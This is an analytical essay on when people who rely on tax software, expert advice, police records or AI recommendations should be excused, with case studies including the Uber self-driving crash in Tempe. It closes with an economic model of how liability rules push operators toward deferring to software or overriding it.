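Blaming tax software became a famous excuse in 2009, when Timothy Geithner, then the nominee for Treasury secretary, implied that TurboTax was partly to blame for errors of around $50,000 in his tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had waived his penalties. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) describes how other taxpayers then tried the "TurboTax defense" and lost. One of them, Aileen Lam, had put her trading losses on the wrong form and cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner at her trial. The U.S.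 Tax Court accepted that she had acted in good faith, but she had not consulted a professional or the IRS website, and nothing was wrong with the software.

In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), a U.S. Tax Court judge lifted a $1,859 penalty on Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney whose tax return omitted interest his wife had received from a trust. The interest was reported on a form that neither of them had seen before. Olsen upgraded to a more sophisticated version of his software and entered the trust's details correctly, but he made a typing error that kept the amount off the return. He ran the program's checks and reviewed the return, but still missed the error. The judge lifted the penalty because the error was isolated and Olsen had made a real effort to get the return right.

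Marr objects that the defence didn't fit the facts, since the mistake was Olsen's own. That seems right, but it makes the case more interesting here, because the judge excused Olsen mainly because of his effort to check, not the software's authority. The ruling sets no precedent. Marr also says Olsen was the first to win with this defence, but that isn't clear, since Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *What Level of Diligence Must a Taxpayer Prove to Overcome a Penalty* says a taxpayer named Ronald Thompson succeeded with a software defence in 2007.

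Taxpayers who don't check the return their software prepares do badly. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Hopson v. Comm'r*, a man who had used tax software for nearly 20 years filed the program's return without reading it, and the return left out payments that he knew were income. The Busches paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their program ignored the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*. The program's design contributed to the mistake, but that hardly mattered because anyone who read the return would have noticed a deduction a hundred times too large.

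In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), the U.S. Tax Court left open whether a defect in tax software could excuse a taxpayer's error. Two former homeowners had each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time buyers and blamed TurboTax. They lost partly because they gave no evidence of what they had typed or how the program had responded, so they could not show a fault in it.

A Phoenix car auction house came closer in 2025. Businesses must report cash payments above $10,000, and Dealers Auto Auction had bought reporting software after failing to file some reports in 2014. For 2016 the software produced 116 forms, and the IRS found that another 266 were due. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* explains that the Tax Court accepted that a malfunction could excuse a firm that had used its software correctly. But the firm could not prove a malfunction,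 and the number of forms had fallen from at least 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016. According to Ling's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, the firm replied that the program was "generating some information returns". Each of the 116 forms may have looked normal. The warning sign was the total, which a manager is much more likely to see than a clerk handling one sale.

Jiaxing Huang has the best software defence so far. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to help her move to the United States and buy a house. TurboTax's guidance for users who received a gift was "you don't report anything", which is wrong for large gifts from abroad. Huang filed the missing forms soon after she learned of the rule, and the IRS charged her more than $91,000 in penalties, which it later reduced to about $36,500. In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025),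 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss her claim for a refund. Thomson Reuters' *Foreign gift penalty suit partially survives IRS attempt to dismiss* reports that in May 2026 the same court let a similar claim proceed from Jinming Zhang, another TurboTax user, who had received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China.

The court in Huang's case held only that it was too early to reject her claim. Farrell Fritz's *Failure to File IRS Form 3520 Reasonable Cause Penalty Relief* says the court likened TurboTax to a competent professional, but in the order that comparison is Huang's argument. An earlier TurboTax user lost in the same district in 2018, after the evidence was in. The Tax Court has also said, in *Dasent* (2018), that software does not count as professional advice.

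Reliance on a general-purpose chatbot is harder to defend. The IRS has warned that "taxpayers should not rely on AI-generated responses to complex tax questions" (quoted in RealClearMarkets, *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI*, 2026). That warning lets the government argue that reliance was unreasonable from the start, however good the chatbot is. In *The TurboTax Defense*, Rodney Mock and Nancy Shurtz argue that the courts missed a chance to say when that defense is justified and that the Treasury should do so in detailed rules.

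### Company directors

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), their directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees. To rely on an outsider, a director must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence", and the outsider must have been chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), an online casebook, explains that directors can't be expected to verify every detail that comes before them.

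In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement, and they had no study of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". The talk didn't qualify as a report the directors could rely on under the statute, because the chief executive didn't know the terms of the deal.

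*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a Disney executive's severance pay, lists ways shareholders can defeat the protection directors get for relying on experts. Two of them are relevant to algorithms. Shareholders can show that the expert was chosen carelessly and that the directors were responsible for that choice, or that the board overlooked something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

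Lawyers disagree about whether directors with a personal stake in a decision should have the defence. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that they should if they relied reasonably and in good faith. In *Neonatology*, by contrast, the adviser had the conflict of interest, and it damaged the advice.

The statute's phrase for an outside expert is "any other person", which does not naturally include software. A finance director could still include an AI forecast in a report to the board, and the board would then be relying on someone who could explain the forecast and answer questions about it. A nurse or police officer who gets the output directly has no such person to rely on.

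### Official statements of the law

Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but there is an exception for people whom the state misled. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute had removed that right, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court overturned convictions obtained this way because the state had punished people for doing what it had told them they could do.

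The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, limits the defence to reliance on official sources, including statutes, court decisions, and interpretations by the body responsible for the relevant law. A private lawyer's opinion isn't enough, presumably because people could shop around for a convenient one. The defendant must also prove that the reliance was reasonable.

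Congress wrote a similar rule for tax penalties. The IRS must cancel a penalty that its own written advice caused if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and supplied adequate and accurate information. The taxpayer needs an actual official statement. James Clark, a freelance film reviewer, relied on what he took to be an IRS concession about self-employment tax. Current Federal Tax Developments reports that the Tax Court ruled against him on both the tax and the penalty.

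California's tax department planned to have generative AI compile information for call-centre staff to review and read to callers, according to Tax Notes' *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025). Taxpayers who rely on the department's written advice don't have to pay tax, penalties or interest that result directly from a mistake in it. This protection doesn't cover spoken advice, because only documents can serve as evidence. So a caller who follows an AI's mistake still has to pay, even though the answer was text on the employee's screen.

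This body of law is the hardest to extend to operators. Most algorithmic guidance concerns facts, such as whether a tumour is present, rather than what the law permits. The defence also rests on the idea that it is unfair for the state to punish someone it misled. A detective might argue that the state misled them through software the police force supplied, but the person wrongly arrested did not mislead anyone.

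### Police records, plate readers and face matches

American courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. *United States v. Leon* (1984) created an exception for officers who reasonably rely on a judge's warrant that later turns out to be invalid. The exception does not apply if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, or if the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

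The Supreme Court extended this to computer records in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995). Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for a traffic offence, and their computer showed a warrant for his arrest that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. The officers found marijuana. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because court staff had apparently made the mistake, and excluding it would not deter them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed, but wrote that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had "no mechanism to ensure its accuracy over time" and routinely led to false arrests.

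In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a neighbouring county sheriff's records still showed a warrant that had been withdrawn five months earlier. A clerk discovered the mistake within minutes, but the arrest had already happened. The court allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the error was isolated negligence. It suggested that such evidence could be excluded if the record-keeping was reckless or, in some circumstances, if there was "recurring or systemic negligence".

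These three cases decided what evidence a jury could hear, not claims for damages. But in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) the Supreme Court applied the *Leon* standard of reasonableness to officers sued for damages over warrants, so the reasoning applies to such suits to some extent.

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* is closer to algorithmic guidance. One night in 2009, a camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen grey GMC truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The car's crew could not read the plate in the dark, and the camera's photograph was blurred, but they radioed the match to other officers. Sergeant Ja Han Kim followed Green without reading the whole plate because he assumed the crew had confirmed it. Officers then held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

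A trial judge ruled for the police, but in 2014 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, sent the case back for a jury to decide. It held that an unconfirmed match does not by itself justify a stop, and it denied Kim immunity at that stage. San Francisco later settled. Kim could have read the plate, whereas the officers in Evans's case had no quick way to discover the error at the roadside, because his record looked exactly like a correct one. Green's case also shows that a check can be missed when each of two operators leaves it to the other.

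Lawsuits over face recognition raise the same problem, but the error is less obvious. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched a poor surveillance image to an old driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had only seen the theft on video. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would need independent evidence before arresting anyone on a face match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

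The ban on relying on such line-ups is sensible because the software picks people who look like the suspect, and a witness who chooses one of them may only be confirming the resemblance. Two identifications based on the same likeness are worth much less than two independent ones.

The 2026 ruling against Detective Kilmer in Kentucky fits this pattern. His alleged silence about where the name came from also matches *Leon*'s exception for officers who mislead the judge. That silence would count against him even if the software were excellent. His case is at an early stage, and the suits in Nevada and against the city of Fargo do not appear to have produced a ruling on whether relying on a match was reasonable.

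### The conditions in common

No single statute or ruling sets out all five of these conditions, but each field has something close to them.

| Condition | Tax advice | Company directors | Official statements | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent source | Professional with enough expertise | Expert selected with reasonable care | Body responsible for the law | Neutral judge, or records without routine errors |
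| Full and accurate inputs | Taxpayer supplies the facts | Presenter knows the terms of the deal | Taxpayer's written question gives the facts | Officer is candid with the judge |
| Question within the source's field | Tax treatment of the item | Matter within the expert's competence | Law that the body administers | Whether a warrant exists, or a plate is listed as stolen |
| Good faith | Real reliance on the advice | Real and honest reliance | Honest belief that the act is lawful | No use of a record known to be false |
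| No warning signs | No known conflict of interest or glaring error | Nothing obvious ignored | Nothing that makes reliance unreasonable | No visible defect or mismatch |
| What success removes | The penalty, but not the tax | Personal liability | The conviction | The bar on the evidence, and sometimes damages |

The last row matters when applying these rules to operators. When a taxpayer is excused, the Treasury still collects the tax. But an operator's mistake usually injures a third person, so excusing the operator on the same terms would leave that person uncompensated unless the deployer or developer pays.

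### Where an AI recommendation fits badly

A client can judge an accountant's competence from a licence and a reputation. The nearest equivalent for software is a measured error rate, but the rate for people like the one in front of the operator may be unknown. Suppose a program is right for 95 percent of 10,000 patients. It could be right for 96 percent of the 9,500 who resemble its training data and only 76 percent of the 500 who don't. An operator who knows only the average would expect one error in 20 for a patient in the small group, but the true figure is nearly one in four. If nobody has measured the difference, it seems wrong to blame the operator for not knowing it. The operator has less of an excuse if they can see that the patient is unlike those on whom the developer tested the program.

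The operator usually didn't choose the program either. Under *Brehm*, a careless selection counts only against the people responsible for it, which would be a fair rule here. A nurse could then assume that the hospital had chosen competently, and the hospital would have to defend its choice. O'Connor's limit should still apply to operators who have seen the tool fail repeatedly. An injured person suing a city police force would also have to show a policy or custom under *Monell*. A decision to buy an unreliable tool might count as one.

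The condition about inputs assumes that the person relying on the advice supplied the facts. Much software takes its data directly from a medical record or a camera, and the operator may never see what it used. It would be reasonable to hold operators responsible only for inputs that they entered or could easily inspect. But operators know things that aren't in the software's data, such as a suspect's alibi or something a patient mentioned in passing. A good accountant asks follow-up questions to find such facts. Some AI systems also prompt for them, but a tool that only produces a risk score does not.

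It can be hard to tell whether a question lies within the software's field. A face search ranks photographs by resemblance, so a detective who treats the top result as the culprit is using it to answer a question outside its field. A general chatbot will answer almost anything, so its field has no clear limits. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) warns that chatbots may get complex tax questions wrong, but users may not know which of their questions are complex. Huang apparently did not know that a gift from abroad was different from any other gift.

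Good faith is the easiest condition for an operator to meet, and it excludes few people. Even someone with severe automation bias relies on the software sincerely. The condition mainly excludes operators who had already decided what to do and cite the output as a pretext. Proving that would usually take a record of what the operator thought before seeing the output.

Opaque reasoning causes the most trouble for the last condition. A careful client may notice a factual error in the reasons a tax lawyer's letter gives, but a bare score comes with no reasons to check. An operator who relied on one could therefore nearly always say that there were no warning signs, and the excuse would be stronger the less the program explained.

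Courts could avoid this by expecting more of operators when the software gives no reasons and a check is quick. Kim only had to read a number plate. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI cites, and Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes how the Tax Court dealt with invented citations in *Clinco* (2026). When a check is slow or no better than the software, courts would have to rely more on evidence of the software's competence.

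### A case that passes and a case that fails

Suppose a hospital doctor is prescribing an antibiotic whose safe dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function. She uses a dosing program that the hospital tested on its own patients, including people with weak kidneys, and that recommended an unsafe dose once in 2,000 prescriptions. She confirms the weight and the blood test on the screen. But an overnight update has introduced a fault that makes some doses a fifth too high. The recommended dose is still within the range in the hospital's reference book, so she prescribes it, and the patient suffers kidney damage.

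She meets all five conditions. The program was competent for patients like this one, the inputs were right, and it was designed for dosing. She relied on it honestly and saw nothing odd. Calculating the dose by hand would have caught the error. But if each calculation takes ten minutes, doctors would spend about 333 hours for every unsafe dose they could hope to catch, and they would make mistakes of their own. She should be excused, which in a malpractice suit would mean a finding of no breach. The patient's better claim is against whoever released or installed the update without testing it.

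Suppose a detective has a blurred image of a shoplifter. Face recognition software compares it with five million photographs. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, the search will produce about five false matches, whether or not the shoplifter's photograph is among them. The detective takes the top result, a man who lives 300 miles away and has a neck tattoo that the shoplifter lacks. A shop assistant picks the man's photograph from a line-up. The detective applies for a warrant and tells the judge that a witness identified the man, but does not mention the software.

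The reliance defence should fail, even if the detective is sincere and the software is the best available. The image was poor, and the program could only show a resemblance. The tattoo and the distance were warning signs that took no expertise to notice. The line-up added little because the software had already picked the man for his looks, and the judge never had the chance to ask about any of this. If the man had no such tattoo, his car appeared on the shop's car-park camera that afternoon and the detective told the judge everything, the arrest could be reasonable even if the man turned out to be innocent.

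## Whether it is fair to blame an operator with little control

The rules on reasonable reliance require people to notice obvious warning signs. That seems fair for a detective who could have seen that the suspect had a tattoo and the shoplifter did not. The requirement is harder to defend for an operator who has a few seconds to react or has watched the same system work correctly for months. Such an operator may fail the legal test without seeming to deserve blame.

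The argument for excusing them runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew or should have known of the danger, had some control over what happened and had a fair chance to act otherwise.
2. Many operators of fast, opaque or usually reliable systems lack at least one of these.
3. Those operators therefore do not deserve blame when they follow the system, or fail to stop it, and somebody is hurt.

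### Testing the premises

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but it does not specify when the operator must have had control. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him if he set off knowing he was exhausted. Losing control excuses an operator only if the loss was not their own fault. The words "should have known" are also contentious, because some philosophers think that people who never realised they were taking a risk are not blameworthy, however careless they were. If they are right, much ordinary negligence deserves no blame, whether or not software is involved.

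The second premise is true of some operators and false of others. A fast system can leave an operator no chance to act otherwise, as largely happened to the Patriot crew. An opaque system can also keep an operator from knowing whether its output is right. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, gives the example of a hospital tool that finds tumours from pixel patterns no human can see, so a doctor can't verify its findings by looking harder. But operators of opaque systems often have other evidence they can check. The San Francisco sergeant who stopped the wrong car could have read its plate without knowing how the plate reader worked.

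Automation bias grows with a system's reliability, so a better system can make its human supervisor worse at supervising. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, writes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that "humans are very poor at this task", referring to monitoring automation for failures. Htin describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant ignored a clearly marked exit and followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned.

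This evidence shows that failure is common, but not that it is unavoidable, since the participants could have turned towards the marked exit. Still, if nearly everybody fails at a task, it is hard to say that one person who failed did worse than we could fairly expect. An operator who relies on this argument would need to show that nearly everybody would have failed in their situation too, and the average performance of supervisors is only part of the evidence for that.

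Even then, the conclusion is only about blame. People sometimes owe compensation for harm they weren't to blame for, and their employers often do.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people can misattribute responsibility to the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, while the operator takes the blame.

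One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers mostly reported human error as the cause.

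Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

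Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

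She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks those perceptions can influence liability. Her examples also support a narrower conclusion than the control argument needs. She accepts that the operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She objects that designers, managers and regulators escaped notice. That is a reason to blame more people, and perhaps to blame the operators less, but not necessarily to excuse them.

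### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene. The software was driving and had given Vasquez no recommendation. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, so her mistake was failing to override the software. A crew supervising an automatic Phalanx gun can make the same kind of mistake.

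The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
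| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Once it calculated that a crash was imminent, it delayed hard braking for a second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

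Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put the phone. This included 26.5 seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

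Uber had made such inattention more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

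The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

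Uber settled with Herzberg's family while police were still investigating, as The Drive's *Uber Settles With Family of Pedestrian Killed by Its Self-Driving Car* reports. The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. This removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa. She also recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately. The NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture eight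 months later.

Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. A conviction could have meant eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, and that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

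Because of the plea, no trial settled what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading messages in a program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Soon after the crash, she told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. If her lawyers were right, her distraction was partly connected to her job, and she is less to blame than someone watching television.

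### What each side takes from Tempe

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only." On this view, the case is hardly about automation. Uber had trained Vasquez and banned phones, and Herzberg was visible in time. Vasquez's lawyer replied that once Uber had left her alone in the car, "it was not a question of if but when."

Htin also thinks the public and the courts focused on the wrong thing. He treats the streaming as a symptom of the job, because people who passively watch a reliable system disengage and look for stimulation. Marc Green, on his site Visual Expert, finds it highly surprising that the NTSB accepted the research on declining vigilance and still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

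The lawyer's "if but when" argument is stronger against Uber than in defence of Vasquez. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Suppose, to use invented rates, that one trip in 1,000 required the operator to prevent a crash, and that operators failed one time in 20. Uber should then have expected about 50 emergencies and two or three crashes. An accident can therefore be nearly certain for a company and still avoidable for each operator. In this example, an operator would prevent the crash 19 times out of 20, and could improve those odds by not using her phone.

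If Vasquez was watching the show, it was fair to blame her for that choice. It is much less clear that she should have been the only one to face charges. The control argument would apply better to an operator who left her phone in her bag, watched the road for hours and then lost focus for five seconds. That operator might also have hit Herzberg, but she would not have chosen to look away.

### Policies that depend on human oversight

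Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by promising that a person will check it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can satisfy by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

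Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently override risk scores, but often to jail people whose scores favor release. Training and explicit instructions to verify an output reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it. The task is also somewhat contradictory, since agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its bad predictions.

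Green also complains that the promise of oversight protects the institution that adopted the tool. An agency can praise the algorithm as more accurate than people and, when it fails, blame the person who should have overruled it. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The police force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the force's leaders had decided to use it.

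That figure also weakens the detective's excuse, if he knew it. Someone who relies on a source that is nearly always wrong can't claim that its reliability made him complacent. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible.

The evidence that oversight fails has exceptions. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. He also thinks that better procedures, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the output, could help somewhat. Even if an oversight policy performs badly on average, a particular operator may have faced an error that was easy to catch. His findings are therefore a better argument against relying on oversight as the main safeguard than for excusing everyone who performs it.

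He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification for public approval. This would also help courts judge operators. If an agency's own tests showed that staff missed most errors of a certain kind, the agency would struggle to justify disciplining an employee for missing one.

### The case against an excuse

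Professionals usually know that supervising a machine is part of their job, and they are paid for it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though the autopilot may do most of the flying. A pilot who accepts that role can't easily deny responsibility after a crash.

This is convincing for duties the person is able to perform. Nobody forced Uber's operators to use their phones. But agreeing to stay alert for hours does not make someone capable of it, and employees often have little say over changes to their job. Vasquez began training when Uber still put two people in each car, and switched to working alone that October. An operator who knows that the task has become impossible should probably report it, if they can do so without losing their job. Beyond that, the employer who designed the task is more to blame.

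A second objection is that negligence law applies an objective standard. Courts regularly hold drivers liable for brief lapses that every driver has now and then, without asking whether the driver could have avoided them. Exempting people who work with software would be odd.

Htin replies that no reasonable person can meet some of the demands now placed on operators. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden *B* of checking a tumour that no human can see is effectively infinite, so failing to check it is not negligent. He worries that courts will instead reason backwards from the injury and assume that someone must have omitted a precaution. His reply works only for impossible checks. A doctor who could not have seen the tumour could still be negligent for ignoring a symptom that contradicted the software. The reply is also weaker for the supervisor whose attention drifts. She can watch the road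 at any given moment, though not without ever lapsing, so she might well lose in a civil court.

Excusing the operator may also leave injured people with no one to sue and no compensation. Yet an operator is often the worst source of compensation, because few nurses or test drivers could pay for a death, whereas Uber could and did. Deployers can also spread the cost through insurance and prices, and they decide how many operators to assign. Developers can reduce errors for every user at once, while an operator can only catch them one at a time.

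If a court finds that the operator committed no breach, the family must normally prove that the employer was itself at fault. Htin proposes to make that easier by treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a system without designing the job around human abilities, which includes training people for the system's failures. When a system causes harm that nobody can explain, he would have courts presume that the developer was negligent unless it can prove that it followed a recognised safety standard. Compliance paperwork could then become a shield against liability, much as human oversight is now. A simpler alternative is to keep treating the operator's lapse as a breach, make the employer pay and forbid it to recover the money from the operator.

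The most serious objection is that an excuse can leave nobody answerable, a problem that also arises with mistakes in war. Polk had already cleared Uber, so if prosecutors had excused Vasquez as well, nobody would have faced criminal charges over Herzberg's death. But the absence of other defendants does not make an operator more blameworthy. Convicting an operator for that reason would only hide the failure to hold anyone else responsible, and would make it easier for the company to avoid scrutiny. The better response is to hold deployers and developers responsible for their own decisions, but that depends on legislators and courts. Where they haven't done so, excusing operators harms victims, because nobody answers for what happened to them.

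### Damages, punishment and discipline

The argument from lack of control matters least for damages. A court can order compensation for a lapse without implying that the operator is a bad person, and the employer or insurer usually pays. An objective standard is therefore easier to defend in a civil suit, provided the operator does not have to pay personally.

Criminal punishment is different because a conviction publicly condemns the defendant and can send them to prison. A deployer can pay damages but cannot serve a prison sentence for the operator, so the operator's own knowledge and control should count for much more. Vasquez admitted to "recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death". That description fits an operator who decides to watch television while a test car drives through a city at night, but not one whose mind wandered, because she took no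 risk knowingly. Criminal negligence is a closer question, but it usually requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a lapse that most people would have in the same seat does not meet that standard.

Professional discipline is partly meant to prevent future harm. A hospital may stop a nurse from supervising a dosing program because she repeatedly misses its errors, even if she is trying her best, without claiming that she deserves punishment. Retraining her or moving her to another post would prevent harm as well as a reprimand would. Dismissal as a punishment needs a better reason, such as the deliberate breach of a rule that the employee could have followed, like Uber's ban on phones.

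A deployer that disciplines an employee is also often judging a failure it helped to cause, a risk that courts mostly avoid. Detroit's police leaders could punish the detective without examining their own decision to use the software. A licensing board or an outside investigator would be better placed to judge whether the employee had a fair chance of catching the error.

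## How liability changes the decision to check and override

A ruling about an operator like Vasquez gives other operators a reason to change how they work, whatever she herself deserves. A doctor has less reason to check software if she expects to be excused for following it, and less reason to act on her doubts if she expects to be sued after overriding it. Economists have modelled these effects by assuming that operators compare the expected consequences for themselves. That assumption is too simple for most nurses and detectives, but it helps predict the direction in which a rule will change their behaviour.

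### The decision to override

Suppose software advises a doctor not to treat a patient. If the patient is ill after all, following the advice does 10 units of harm. If the patient is healthy, needless treatment does 1 unit. Correct decisions do no harm. Let *p* be the doctor's own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. The expected harm is 10*p* if she defers and 1 − *p* if she overrides, so overriding is better for society when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. She should therefore treat the patient whenever *p* is above about 9 percent, even when the advice is probably right, because missing an illness does ten times as much harm as treating a healthy person.

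Now suppose the doctor personally bears a share *s* of the harm when she wrongly defers and a share *t* when she wrongly overrides. These shares can stand for damages, higher insurance premiums, discipline or months of litigation. If she considers only her own costs, she overrides when

*p* > *t* / (*t* + 10*s*).

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out and the threshold stays at 1/11. But suppose the law excuses most mistaken deference, so that the doctor bears 20 percent of the harm after deferring and all of it after overriding. The threshold then rises to 1/3. A doctor who sees a 25 percent chance of illness will follow the advice, although the expected harm is 2.5 units if she follows it and only 0.75 if she doesn't. This is called defensive deference. She follows advice she thinks she should reject because she bears a smaller share of the harm if she is wrong to defer than if she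 is wrong to override.

With the shares reversed, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. The result is defensive override, in which she treats a patient who has a 3 percent chance of being ill because needless treatment has so little consequence for her. If the law fully excuses deference, she never gains by overriding, however sure she is that the software is wrong.

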